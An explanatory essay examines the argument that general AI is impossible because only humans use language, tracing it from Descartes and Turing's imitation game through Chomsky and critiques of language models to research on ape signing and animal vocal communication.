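# Language as evidence that general AI is impossible: the argument and what language models show

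## What is the argument from language against general AI?

The argument from language holds, roughly, that general artificial intelligence is impossible, or at least a very long way off, because a machine with general intelligence would have to use language and only human beings can. People who make the argument often add that common sense, feeling and other human qualities will also be slow to build. Philosophers, programmers and journalists had all made versions of the argument before chatbots began to write fluent prose, and some still do.

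General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do, about as well as people do them. Definitions vary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a definition that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and argues against. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts, some requiring a typical worker's ability in most professions and some the best expert's ability in nearly everything. Researchers also disagree on how to measure progress towards AGI, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticizes this lack of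 agreement.

Whether general AI is possible can depend on how it is defined. An essayist at The Hinternet who had called AGI impossible later conceded having argued against a definition that AGI's defenders don't hold. A general AI only has to be able to learn Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Uzbekistan, rather than know it already.

### A popular version

*The subtle art of language*, an essay that Big Think published and Freethink reprinted, makes the argument plainly. People often mean something other than what their words literally mean. If the lead actor in a Broadway show turns up drunk and performs terribly, someone might joke that the show displayed "peak professionalism and wit", and any ordinary listener would hear the insult. The essay argues that a machine would miss it because machines take words at face value. Its examples are Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and Sophia, a humanoid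 robot with Saudi citizenship that can make over 60 facial expressions while holding a trivial conversation. On hearing the joke, Sophia might reply that the actor was in fact unprofessional and drunk.

People understand one another partly by working out what others feel and intend. The author argues that AI systems fail because they cannot detect these states, and that engineers cannot give them the ability because how people do it is a mystery and "it is impossible to code for something we don't understand".

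The complaint was an old one. Zawacki (2015), in *Why Can't Robots Understand Sarcasm?*, had already tried a sarcastic "you're brilliant" on Siri after it fumbled a song request. It has also lasted: in May 2025 The New York Times, in an article quoted on Slashdot, still reported no hard evidence that AI could recognise irony or feel empathy. (The part about irony, at least, is something researchers can test, and they have.)

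### The argument step by step

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, boil the argument down to one sentence. Sceptics think general AI impossible, they write, because language use is "apparently human-only", and they expect other essential human qualities to take "a while". Spelled out, the first half needs three premises:

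1. Only humans use language.
2. General AI needs language.
3. What only humans do, machines cannot do.

The conclusion of the first half of the argument is that general AI is impossible. The second half is weaker and does not depend on the first. It is that general AI also needs common sense, feeling, intention, creativity and perhaps a body, and that these will take a very long time to develop.

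Hardly anyone states premise 3 explicitly, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it or something like it. The argument is valid once premise 3 is included, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute if general AI means doing the intellectual work people do, since so much of that work happens in language. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), by Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, takes fluent dialogue to be a necessary condition of general AI and explicitly infers that if no machine can manage dialogue, general AI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith also quote the AI researchers Pennachin and Goertzel, who disagreed. They held that dialogue would be enough to establish general intelligence, but that a machine could have general intelligence without it, because the machine need not simulate human intelligence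 accurately.

Premise 1 draws on a deep-rooted idea. *Non-Human Words* (Rees, 2022) describes the modern concept of the human as the only being capable of reason and language. But the premise is ambiguous, because it may mean that only humans have used language so far or that only humans can. The second reading already asserts that machines cannot use language, which is the point in dispute. The first is only a historical claim, so the argument would then depend entirely on premise 3.

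Premise 3 doesn't support the conclusion. The argument needs a rule that machines can't do what only humans have done, and chess is a counterexample. Only humans once played chess, but computers now thoroughly beat the best human players. The Freethink essay itself describes this to show how narrow such machines are.

Flight is a good parallel. In 1700, only animals had ever flown under their own power, and nobody understood how birds did it, but neither fact showed that aircraft were impossible.

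Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine either, but in that case the laws of thermodynamics rule out every possible design. A defender of the argument from language has to give a similarly general reason why no machine could use language. The reason might lie in the nature of language, which perhaps requires consciousness, a body, or a life among other speakers, or in the nature of machines, if computing is the wrong kind of process for using language.

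Some sceptics accept this burden. *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), the University at Buffalo's announcement of a book by Landgrebe and Smith, makes the comparison with perpetual motion. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) say the reason is that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that produce human intelligence. If true, a claim of this kind could show that general AI is impossible.

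### "Impossible" and "far off"

Sceptics conclude either that general AI is impossible or that it is far off, and the two claims need quite different evidence. The claim that it is impossible has to hold for every machine anyone could ever build. No number of failures like Siri's failure to get a joke can establish that, but a single success would refute it. The claim that general AI is far off is a forecast, which needs a list of missing abilities and reasons to think each will take long. The forecast can be wrong by a few years or by centuries, and sceptics should revise it whenever a machine gains one of those abilities. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), an earlier paper by Yampolskiy with the same main title as the survey, separates the two claims, listing "Too Far" among objections about priorities and "Superintelligence is Impossible" among technical objections.

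Popular writing tends to merge the claim that general AI is impossible with the claim that it is far off. The Freethink essay ends by allowing that general AI "might be possible in the distant future", then adds that without a full understanding of language it "certainly will remain impossible". Read charitably, this means that general AI is impossible until people understand language completely, which they may do one day. That is a conditional claim about timing, and it doesn't rule general AI out.

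The survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy turns a claim that general AI is far off into a claim that it is impossible. For the claim about language, they cite William Dembski's review of Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Mind Matters as *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Dembski writes that Larson "does not argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible". According to Dembski, Larson argued that general AI was nowhere near because nobody yet had a way to represent in a computer the knowledge behind semantics (what words mean in context) and pragmatics (how people convey more than, or other than, the literal meaning).

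The survey's source for "a while" is IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), a collection of short interviews. In it, Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, said that caring, empathy, sharing, ingenuity and innovation might be beyond machines for a long time. He gave no date, but others did, and their answers show how wide a range of times "far off" can cover. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans to take well over 100 years. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, thought it could be 20 to 50 years before machines read, comprehended and reasoned about novel situations as fluently as people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said machines would match people by 2029 in the areas where people were still ahead.

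Another common proposal is that general intelligence requires a body as well as language. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, argue that knowing how to use a language is not yet intelligence, and that a general AI would have to handle both verbal and non-verbal interaction, in both virtual and physical surroundings. Text covers only one of these four combinations, verbal interaction in virtual surroundings. Their argument supports more work on robots and perception, and they present it that way, offering a definition of AGI that they expect machines to meet.

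### What a language model is

The one remaining general reason in the Freethink essay is that nobody can code what nobody understands. Larson argues similarly, according to a review from the Independent Institute. He says that human-level intelligence requires abductive inference, which means inferring the best explanation for puzzling facts, and that computers don't have human-level intelligence because no one knows how to program such inference. This is a sensible worry about a program whose author has to write every rule, but language models are not built that way.

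Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train them on a great deal of text. As Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) describe in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, the network receives a chunk of text and predicts what is likely to follow. The training process then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between its prediction and the text that actually came next.

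Predicting one word at a time amounts to giving a probability to whole texts. If $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the words in order, then

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the first word, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

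To use invented numbers, a model might give "dogs" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, "chase" 0.05 after "dogs", and "cats" 0.2 after "dogs chase". The probability of the whole text "dogs chase cats" is then 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001. If the third word were "of", the model might give it a probability of only 0.0001, which would make the product two thousand times smaller. To write text, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the end and predicts again.

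The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next word. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.61 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, so lowering the penalty means shifting probability towards the words people wrote.

How much a model must learn to predict a text depends on the text. As Lupyan and colleagues point out, learning that "morning" often follows "Good" takes little beyond simple statistics. Predicting how a friend answers the joke about the drunk actor takes more, and a model that always read the joke literally would tend to guess wrong. If some way of handling irony improves the predictions, training can find it even if no engineer could have written it down as a rule, just as people brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. This reasoning leaves open whether training does find it,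 but our not understanding irony is no longer a reason to think that it can't.

Next-word training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not yet converse well. Developers then train it on examples of tasks done well and with rewards for good answers, so that it learns to converse, follow instructions and act.

### Four questions about using language

"Can a machine use language?" is really several questions, and the theatre will do to separate them.

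One question is whether a machine can converse like a person. For example, it might respond to the joke about the actor so naturally that the person who told it would take the machine for another member of the audience. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed roughly this kind of test to replace the question "Can machines think?"

Knowing a language's grammar is different from being able to use the language for practical ends. English speakers accept "the actor who the critics praised was drunk" and reject "the actor who the critics praised him was drunk", usually without being able to state the rule. Linguists call this knowledge "competence", which is confusing because in everyday speech a competent user of a language is someone who gets things done with it.

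Another question is whether the machine, if it says "poor man", is talking about the actor and means what it says. An article in The Conversation on teaching computers to recognise irony raises the possibility that sorting sentences by the outward signs of irony is different from understanding it, because irony relies on a distinction between outward behaviour and inner belief. A machine without beliefs might therefore produce ironic sentences without being ironic itself.

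Finally, a machine might do all of that and still be unable to handle the varied work of putting on a play, such as finding an understudy, settling refunds and rewriting the second act. *Language Models* (2023) says that general intelligence implies "something much bigger than an ability to do tasks with language". Lupyan and colleagues nevertheless think that language may be the key to achieving it.

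People can also have some of these things without the others. A tourist who knows forty words of Portuguese gets the grammar wrong, but she means what she says and is as intelligent as she was at home.

This is a problem for the argument from language, which needs "use language" to mean the same thing in premises 1 and 2. Premise 2 is most convincing when the phrase means getting things done with words, because general AI by definition has to do that. Premise 1 is most convincing when the phrase means saying something and meaning it. A sceptic who switches between these senses hasn't shown that general AI is impossible, since a machine that meant nothing by its words might still draft a good contract. The sceptic would have to show that a machine cannot do such work without meaning what it says.

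## Why was language thought to separate people from machines?

In 1637 the French philosopher René Descartes gave a general reason why no machine could hold a conversation. It was a good reason, given the machines he knew about, and people still argue over versions of it.

### Descartes's two tests

Descartes thought that living bodies worked like machinery. In *Discourse on the method*, he explained the heartbeat as a result of the arrangement of the heart's parts, much as a clock's motion results from its weights and wheels. He thought that nobody could tell an ape from a machine with the same organs and outward form. Carchidi recounts in *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (2025) that churches and cathedral clocks had by then long contained lifelike mechanical people and angels.

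Descartes proposed two tests that would distinguish a machine in human form from a person, one of which was language. He could easily imagine a machine that asked what you wanted if you touched it in one place and cried out in pain if you touched it in another. But he thought a machine could never arrange words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, which even the dullest people can do.

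His other test was a test of action. A machine might do some things better than people, but it would fail at others, because it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Reason, Descartes wrote, is "an universal instrument", useful on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action. No machine could have enough parts to cope with everything that happens in life. (This is close to a test for general AI, and a chess computer that can do nothing else fails it just as he predicted.)

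Needing a separate arrangement for each response is also why he thought machines would fail the language test. A rough calculation shows how many arrangements a machine would need. Suppose people used only a thousand words and every remark were ten words long. There would be $1000^{10} = 10^{30}$ possible strings of words. If only one in a billion billion were something a person might say, $10^{12}$ remarks would remain, each needing its own arrangement of parts. A sensible reply often depends on earlier remarks too, and there are $(10^{12})^7 = 10^{84}$ possible sequences of seven remarks, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about $10^{80}$).

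Descartes was right that no machine can converse by having a separate part for everything anyone might say, but he wrongly assumed that a machine has to work that way. A pocket calculator can add numbers that nobody has added before, without storing a list of sums. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that a single machine with a fixed structure can, given suitable instructions, carry out any computation that any computing machine can. A language model likewise uses the same weights for every prompt.

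*Classical AI linguistic understanding and the insoluble Cartesian problem* (González, 2019) sets out Descartes's argument in steps, one of which is that physical things can produce only a finite and inflexible range of utterances. That step is false, which removes Descartes's reason for thinking that no machine could converse, though it doesn't show that one can.

Descartes also used his tests to separate people from animals. He observed that magpies and parrots can pronounce words without showing that they understand them, while people born deaf and unable to speak invent signs to express their thoughts. He inferred that the difference couldn't lie in the organs of speech. He concluded that animals had no reason, and that the human soul could not come from matter, so God must have created it specially. This mattered to him because he feared that people who thought animals had souls like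 ours would expect nothing after death.

### If a machine did speak

Descartes stated the language test only as a way to expose impostors. He didn't say what to conclude if a machine passed, because he was sure none would. His follower Géraud de Cordemoy did, in a 1668 book that *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi, 2024) quotes at length. Cordemoy imagined meeting bodies that resembled his own and watching the signs they made. He concluded that he would be unreasonable not to believe they were like him if their signs had nothing to do with the state the bodies were in, fitted the signs he had made, and gave him ideas that were new to him but related to what he already had in mind.

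González reads Descartes differently, and thinks he would have regarded even a machine that managed to use words as an ingenious imitation. That may be so, but it is hard to reconcile with using speech as evidence of a mind. If sensible conversation proves nothing about a machine's mind, it's unclear why it should prove anything about another person's.

In *L'Homme machine* (1747), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie agreed that animals were machines but argued that people were too. The inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had recently built a mechanical duck and flute player, and La Mettrie thought that a talking machine would take more skill to build but that nobody could still call it impossible. He also thought that an ape might learn to speak if taught by the methods then used with deaf pupils. He had no design for a talking machine, and apes have turned out to be poor at speech,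 but his argument didn't depend on either. He argued that if people are made of matter, then matter can talk, because people do.

Inventors later built machines that pronounced words. In 1844 *The Automaton Speaker*, in The Medical Examiner, reported on one that an inventor called Faber had spent eighteen years building. It looked like a bearded Turk and had a rubber tongue and larynx. It welcomed a visiting doctor by name, apologised for its slow enunciation and sang "Hail Columbia". But a human operator chose the words and played them on sixteen keys, and Descartes had already allowed that a machine might utter words.

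### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's game

Digital computers made the question practical. *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* (Crosthwaite, 2011) describes a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man", which the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949. Jefferson cited Descartes on parrots, then demanded more of machines than Descartes had. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", know that it had done so, and feel grief when its valves fused.

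Descartes's language test required only that a machine's replies make sense, which any listener can judge. Jefferson's demand concerns what happens inside the machine before it produces the words, and he gave no method for finding that out.

When The Times asked Turing, who was then also at Manchester, to respond, he said that he didn't think one could draw the line even at sonnets, though "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". He answered more seriously in his 1950 paper, where he argued that, by Jefferson's standard, one could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. People don't apply this standard to each other in practice. When examiners want to know whether a student understands something or has merely learnt it "parrot fashion", they hold an oral examination. Turing imagined a machine being examined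 in this way on a sonnet it had written. The examiner suggests replacing "a summer's day" with "a spring day", and the machine objects that the line wouldn't scan. The examiner then proposes "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

The imitation game turns this examination into a contest. It begins with a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and communicates with them in writing. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator identify her. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, the machine competes against a man. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players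 correctly after five minutes. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so he was predicting that machines would often fool people in a short conversation, but not that nobody could tell the difference.

Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant his test as a real experiment. The philosophers Daniel Dennett, James Moor and Jack Copeland think he did. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) argues that it was a thought experiment, partly because Turing kept changing the players and left out details such as how many interrogators to use. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of his paper aloud with a giggle, and thought Turing meant it as propaganda. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his prediction would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

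Turing used chess as his main example of machine intelligence for several years before he turned to conversation. In 1948 he wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive field to try, "since it is the most human of these activities", but he thought it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves traces Turing's change of mind to late 1949. At a seminar in Manchester that October, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi apparently dismissed chess on the grounds that people can specify its rules, so a machine could play it. Turing then read Jefferson's lecture, and his copy survives with pencil marks beside the passages on the sonnet and Descartes.

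The marks show that Turing read those passages attentively. It is a plausible inference that the passages led him to choose conversation, but the reason he gave was that questions and answers can cover almost any field of human activity. An interrogator can move from poetry to arithmetic to chess, so one conversation can cover much of what both of Descartes's tests cover.

A participant in the Manchester seminars soon replied on Jefferson's side with an article, also called *Can Machines Think?*. It argued that if a machine told us it had toothache or enjoyed strawberries and cream, we would not take these remarks as we take a person's, and might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. But a gramophone record can't answer an unexpected question about why "a spring day" won't scan. The article's argument is stronger for toothache, because a machine might answer every question about pain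 well and feel none.

### The creative aspect of language use

The linguist Noam Chomsky revived Descartes's observations in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966). Chomsky, in the chapter *Creative aspect of language use*, notes that Descartes wrote little about language but that the little he wrote mattered a great deal to his view of people. By the creative aspect of language use, Chomsky means something that everyone does all day and that has nothing to do with literary talent. It has three features:

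- **Freedom from stimulus.** A situation may prompt a remark, but it doesn't cause it. Someone watching a play might whisper that the lead is wonderful, ask about the last bus, or say nothing.
- **Unboundedness.** There is no fixed list of things a person can say.
- **Appropriateness.** Other people recognise the remark as fitting the circumstances, and might have said something similar themselves.

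Chomsky had argued in 1959 that speech is free from the control of stimuli, against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as responses under that control. Chomsky objected that we can't predict what people will say from the stimuli around them, because "we do not know what the current stimuli are until" they respond. If someone looks at a chair and says "red", Skinner can say that the redness was the stimulus. If the same person says "chair", he can say that the stimulus was the chair, so his theory can be made to fit any response.

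To differ from a machine, a speaker must have all three features at once, since machines have long had some of them separately. A program that strings words together at random can go on forever without any stimulus, but its output is rarely appropriate. Station announcements are appropriate, but they come from a short list and the timetable triggers them. A talking calculator can read out any number of correct sums, but the keys pressed determine each one.

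Unlike Descartes, Chomsky didn't infer a soul from this. He split the problem in two. The mathematics of computation explains how a finite brain can produce an unlimited range of sentences, and linguists can study the system that does it. Why a person picks a particular sentence at a particular moment remains, in his view, a mystery, perhaps a permanent one.

### Do language models lack it?

Carchidi argues that language models have none of the three features in the sense that matters. He mainly argues against the proposal that such models are good theories of human language, but his argument is also the most careful recent version of Descartes's language test.

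He grants that models can produce an unlimited variety of sentences, which he calls weak unboundedness, but thinks they lack strong unboundedness, the ability to express an unlimited variety of thoughts. He also grants that chatbots give suitable replies, but calls these replies merely functional, since they are suitable only because developers trained the system to serve its users. And he holds that stimuli control everything a model does. It produces an output whenever it receives an input, the output is a likely continuation of that input, and the model never decides to stay silent or to start a conversation. In his view, picking the next word partly at random doesn't make the model free.

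Unboundedness is the easiest of these to check, because researchers can compare a model's sentences with its training text. Those who did so with GPT-2, an early language model, found new sentence structures as well as some copying. Carchidi's 2025 article nevertheless describes language models as confined to a pre-sorted list of words, phrases or sentences. A model does have a fixed list of tokens, but this need not limit what it can write, just as a fixed alphabet doesn't limit what people can write in English.

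His case against strong unboundedness rests partly on the false statements that models make up, which he takes as a sign that they don't pair words with meanings. This is weak evidence, because people also make things up, and a sentence has to mean something to be false. Whether the model means anything by the sentence is a separate problem, made famous by the philosopher John Searle, and counting how many new sentences a model produces won't solve it.

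People can also judge appropriateness by reading the replies. Carchidi wouldn't accept their verdict, because he excludes replies that serve a goal set by someone else. But a waiter says what the restaurant has trained him to say in order to serve its customers, and his replies are still appropriate. Carchidi's better point is that the waiter could have said something else. That makes appropriateness depend on freedom from stimulus, so most of the case rests on that one feature.

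Some of Carchidi's points concern how people set models up. A model can end its turn without writing anything. A programmer can also keep feeding a model's output back to it as input, so that eventually nearly everything it responds to is its own output. A sceptic can fairly answer that somebody still had to start the program. But people don't choose to be born either, and their senses supply them with input constantly from then on.

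The harder problem is what "not caused" means. If it means that nothing outside the speaker determines what they say, then people qualify, but a model's weights and earlier output are also inside the model. If it means that nothing at all determines it, including brain states, then nobody knows whether people qualify. Carchidi replies that calling a brain state a stimulus makes the word meaningless, and that physical causes can explain how words come to be combined but not what they mean. Both points seem fair, and both apply to models too. He also says that human speech is neither determined nor random. Yet in physics as we know it, whatever happens next follows from what came before, chance, or a mixture of the two. Human speech must either be an exception to this or fail the same standard that models fail.

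What would count as evidence, then? One could measure how far a prompt fixes the reply. If $p(r \mid s)$ is the probability of reply $r$ to prompt $s$, the uncertainty that remains once we know the prompt is

$$H(R \mid s) = -\sum_r p(r \mid s)\,\log_2 p(r \mid s)$$

A machine that always gives the same answer scores 0 bits, and one that chooses evenly among eight answers scores 3. Random text would score very high, so judges would also have to rate whether each reply fits. Replies that differ only in wording should count as one. A person can hear a question for the first time only once, so the human replies would have to come from many people. If a model's fitting replies were much less varied than people's, that would support Carchidi's argument.

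A more demanding trial would leave a system running for weeks without tasks. The system would do well if it raised subjects nobody had given it, returned to them later, and made remarks that the people it talked to found both new and relevant, as Cordemoy required. It would do badly if it repeated itself or drifted into nonsense until an engineer stepped in. Carchidi himself can imagine a machine that acts without prompts or constant repair, and he leaves open whether future systems could use language as people do. Such a trial could not show that the system's remarks had no cause, though this has not been shown about people either.

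Even if Carchidi is entirely right, general AI could still be possible. A translator who speaks only when a client asks can still translate anything, and a general AI could likewise do all its work on request.

### From a soul to a test

Descartes took speech as evidence of reason, and reason as evidence of a soul that no arrangement of matter could produce. This argument weakened in 1861, when the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who could say little except "tan" although his intelligence seemed intact. At the autopsy, Broca found damage in the left frontal part of the brain and inferred that the faculty of articulate language was located there. *Jackson's Parrot*, a study of speech disorders and the writer Samuel Beckett, treats this as the moment when scientists' concept of language broke with Descartes's dualism.

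Jefferson, a brain surgeon, accepted that speech has a physical seat, and said in his lecture that Descartes should have put the soul in the speech areas. But *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the minutes of the October 1949 seminar, records him admitting that the respiratory system is mechanical, "but not 'Mind'". This position was awkward because if speech depends on a particular piece of tissue, one can ask what the tissue does and whether something else could do it.

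In a letter of about June 1951, which Gonçalves reproduces, Turing told the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail. He added that a thinking machine would not be a man, but "another species of the thinking genus".

A few years later the American researchers John McCarthy and Claude Shannon praised Turing's criterion for thinking because it needed no metaphysical notions such as consciousness. But they objected that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in a suitable dictionary. Such a dictionary would need an entry for every conversation that could lead up to a reply, which is far more than any real machine could store. A machine that keeps up with an inventive questioner must therefore be working out its answers somehow. This is evidence of intelligence in the practical sense that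 Turing cared about, though not of a soul, and it wouldn't have satisfied Jefferson. The strength of the evidence depends on how long the conversation lasts and how hard the questioner tries.

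## Is language unique to humans among living things, and does that bear on machines?

Human language appears to be unique among living things, although other species share many of its components. The first premise of the argument from language, that only humans use language, is therefore fairly well supported as a claim about animals, but it gives almost no support to a conclusion about machines.

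### What is supposed to be unique

People who call language unique usually point to speakers' ability to combine meaningful parts without limit, talk about absent things, and put one sentence inside another. In 1960 the American linguist Charles Hockett published a list of thirteen "design features" of language. He called unlimited combination "productivity" and talk of absent things "displacement". Another feature, "duality of patterning", is that languages build meaningful words from a small stock of meaningless sounds, as English makes "cat", "tack" and "act" from the same three sounds.

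Hockett knew that some animals had some of these features. A honeybee returning to the hive dances to indicate where it found flowers that are now out of sight, so bees have displacement of a kind. But a bee can indicate only the last source it visited, not earlier ones or ones it might find in future. Hockett claimed only that no other system had all thirteen features at once, according to Nicolaus Copernicus University's *a new perspective on language*. *The ‘design features’ of language revisited* (Pleyer, Perlman and colleagues, 2025) reviews his list in light of newer research. The paper's announcement, Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *65-year-old framework challenged by modern research*, describes productivity, displacement and even recursion as present "to some extent" in animal communication.

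Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, distinguished a broad language faculty from a narrow one. The broad faculty includes the systems for perceiving and producing signals and for having thoughts to express, and animals share much of it. The narrow faculty is only the computation that links these systems. They hypothesised that it consists of recursion alone, and that recursion is the only part of language unique to humans.

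A recursive rule can apply to its own output. If $S$ is a sentence, then "Mary thinks that $S$" is a sentence too. From "the actor was drunk" we get "Mary thinks that the actor was drunk", then "Bill knows that Mary thinks that the actor was drunk". We can repeat this any number of times, so there is no longest sentence, just as there is no largest whole number. In practice, breath and memory limit how long a sentence a person can say.

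Hauser and colleagues also warned against calling a trait unique before anyone has looked for it in other species. For example, people hear a sharp boundary between "ba" and "pa" even when a machine varies the sound smoothly from one to the other. Scientists thought such boundaries were a special human adaptation to speech until experiments found them in chinchillas, macaques and birds.

### Teaching language to apes

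Apes are poor at producing speech sounds, so in the 1960s and 1970s American psychologists tried teaching them signs or plastic tokens instead. Herbert Terrace of Columbia University ran one of these projects with a chimpanzee called Neam Chimpsky, or Nim. People raised Nim from the age of two weeks and communicated with him in American Sign Language.

By September 1977 Nim had learnt 125 signs, and Terrace, Petitto and colleagues had recorded more than 19,000 of his combinations (*Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, 1979). At first these looked grammatical. When Nim combined a verb such as "tickle" or "hug" with a sign for himself, he put the verb first 788 times and second 158 times. The team found that a habit of making certain signs first and others last couldn't explain the pattern.

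The team changed their minds after studying three and a half hours of videotape, which showed patterns Nim's teachers hadn't noticed. Most of Nim's signing came immediately after a teacher's, and 39 per cent of those replies only repeated some or all of the teacher's signs. The figure for children at a comparable stage was 18 per cent, and it fell to 2 per cent as they progressed. Nim also signed at the same time as his teacher in 71 per cent of the utterances the team examined, usually because he had interrupted.

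Children's sentences get longer as they learn to add information, but the average length of Nim's utterances barely changed over 19 months. His longest utterance had 16 signs, but it only repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" before ending with "you".

Films of other signing apes showed similar prompting. Washoe, an earlier chimpanzee, signed "water bird" when a trainer asked her what a swan was. Terrace and colleagues pointed out that she may have been giving two correct answers, "water" and "bird", since both were present.

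Understanding may be a fairer test than signing. In the best-known study, the psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave a bonobo called Kanzi about 660 spoken requests, and he carried out 72 per cent of them correctly, slightly more than a two-year-old girl did. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* cites his ability to tell "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil", which requires attention to word order. But it also notes an analysis by the linguist Robert Truswell that suggests Kanzi had trouble with hierarchical syntax, the grouping of words into phrases inside larger phrases. Unlike Kanzi, the girl went on to learn this kind of syntax.

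### What animals do among themselves

More recent research is mostly about how animals communicate in the wild. Much of it concerns compositionality, where the meaning of a combination depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. In trivial compositionality the meanings add up, so a French dancer is French and is a dancer. In nontrivial compositionality one part modifies the other, so a bad dancer is bad at dancing but may be an excellent person.

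Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, reported evidence of nontrivial compositionality. Mélissa Berthet spent five months in the Democratic Republic of the Congo making about 700 recordings, and noted some 300 details of the context of each, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted. The team used these details to map the calls, placing those from similar contexts close together, then compared the position of each pair of calls with the positions of its two parts. According to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, four pairs were compositional, and three of those were nontrivial. One pair was a peep (very roughly, "I would like to") followed by a whistle ("let's stay together"), which bonobos use in delicate situations such as sex and dominance displays.

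Berthet said the team didn't yet know what the pairs mean. The linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggested that they might be more like idioms, such as "break a leg". Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, objects that no general rule connects the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole across the pairs. "Bad" adds the same meaning to "bad dancer" and "bad singer", but nobody has found a bonobo call that adds the same meaning to two combinations.

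The statistics are in worse trouble. Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, replaced all the contextual details with coin flips, so that no call could mean anything, and ran the original analysis on 10,000 such datasets. It produced at least one significant result 34.5 per cent of the time, and 84.3 per cent of the time when they left the gaps in the data where they had been. They then devised a test of their own. It takes the variation in context between types of call, $I_B$, as a share of the total variation, $I_T$:

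$$R=\frac{I_B}{I_T}$$

$R$ was 0.121 for the real data. When the labels were shuffled, so that a recording of a peep might count as a whistle, $R$ was at least that high in about 26 per cent of the shuffles.

The 2025 result therefore looks unreliable, but this doesn't show that bonobos lack compositionality. The shuffling test checks whether types of call differ in context, and primatologists generally think that single calls do, so the test may be too weak to detect the difference in data with so many irrelevant details. *Utterance evolution*, a review of how animals combine signals, credits apes with most of the abilities needed to build a complex system of combinations.

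New combinations would be better evidence. Someone who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" understands "bad mopper" the first time she hears it, so she can't have memorised it. Researchers tried something similar with Japanese tits, small birds that follow an alert call with a recruiting call to gather others against a predator. They replaced the recruiting call with that of another species, the willow tit, and the birds responded much as they do to their own pair of calls. Klinedinst isn't convinced, because European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of chickadees that they never live alongside. The Japanese birds may likewise have recognised the sound without applying any rule.

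The evidence from sperm whales is about sounds, and nobody knows what the sounds mean. The whales communicate in codas, short rhythmic series of clicks. Earlier work had sorted codas into two kinds, "a" and "i", by frequency patterns like those that distinguish human vowels. Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, found that the two kinds also behave like vowels in other ways. For example, a-codas are generally longer, and i-codas come in a short and a long version. A click at the edge of a coda sometimes matches the neighbouring coda instead of its own, much as English speakers blur the "d" in "handbag". The study used over 1,100 codas from 15 whales off Dominica, according to Kemeny (2026), in *We’re one step closer to understanding the sperm whale ‘alphabet’*.

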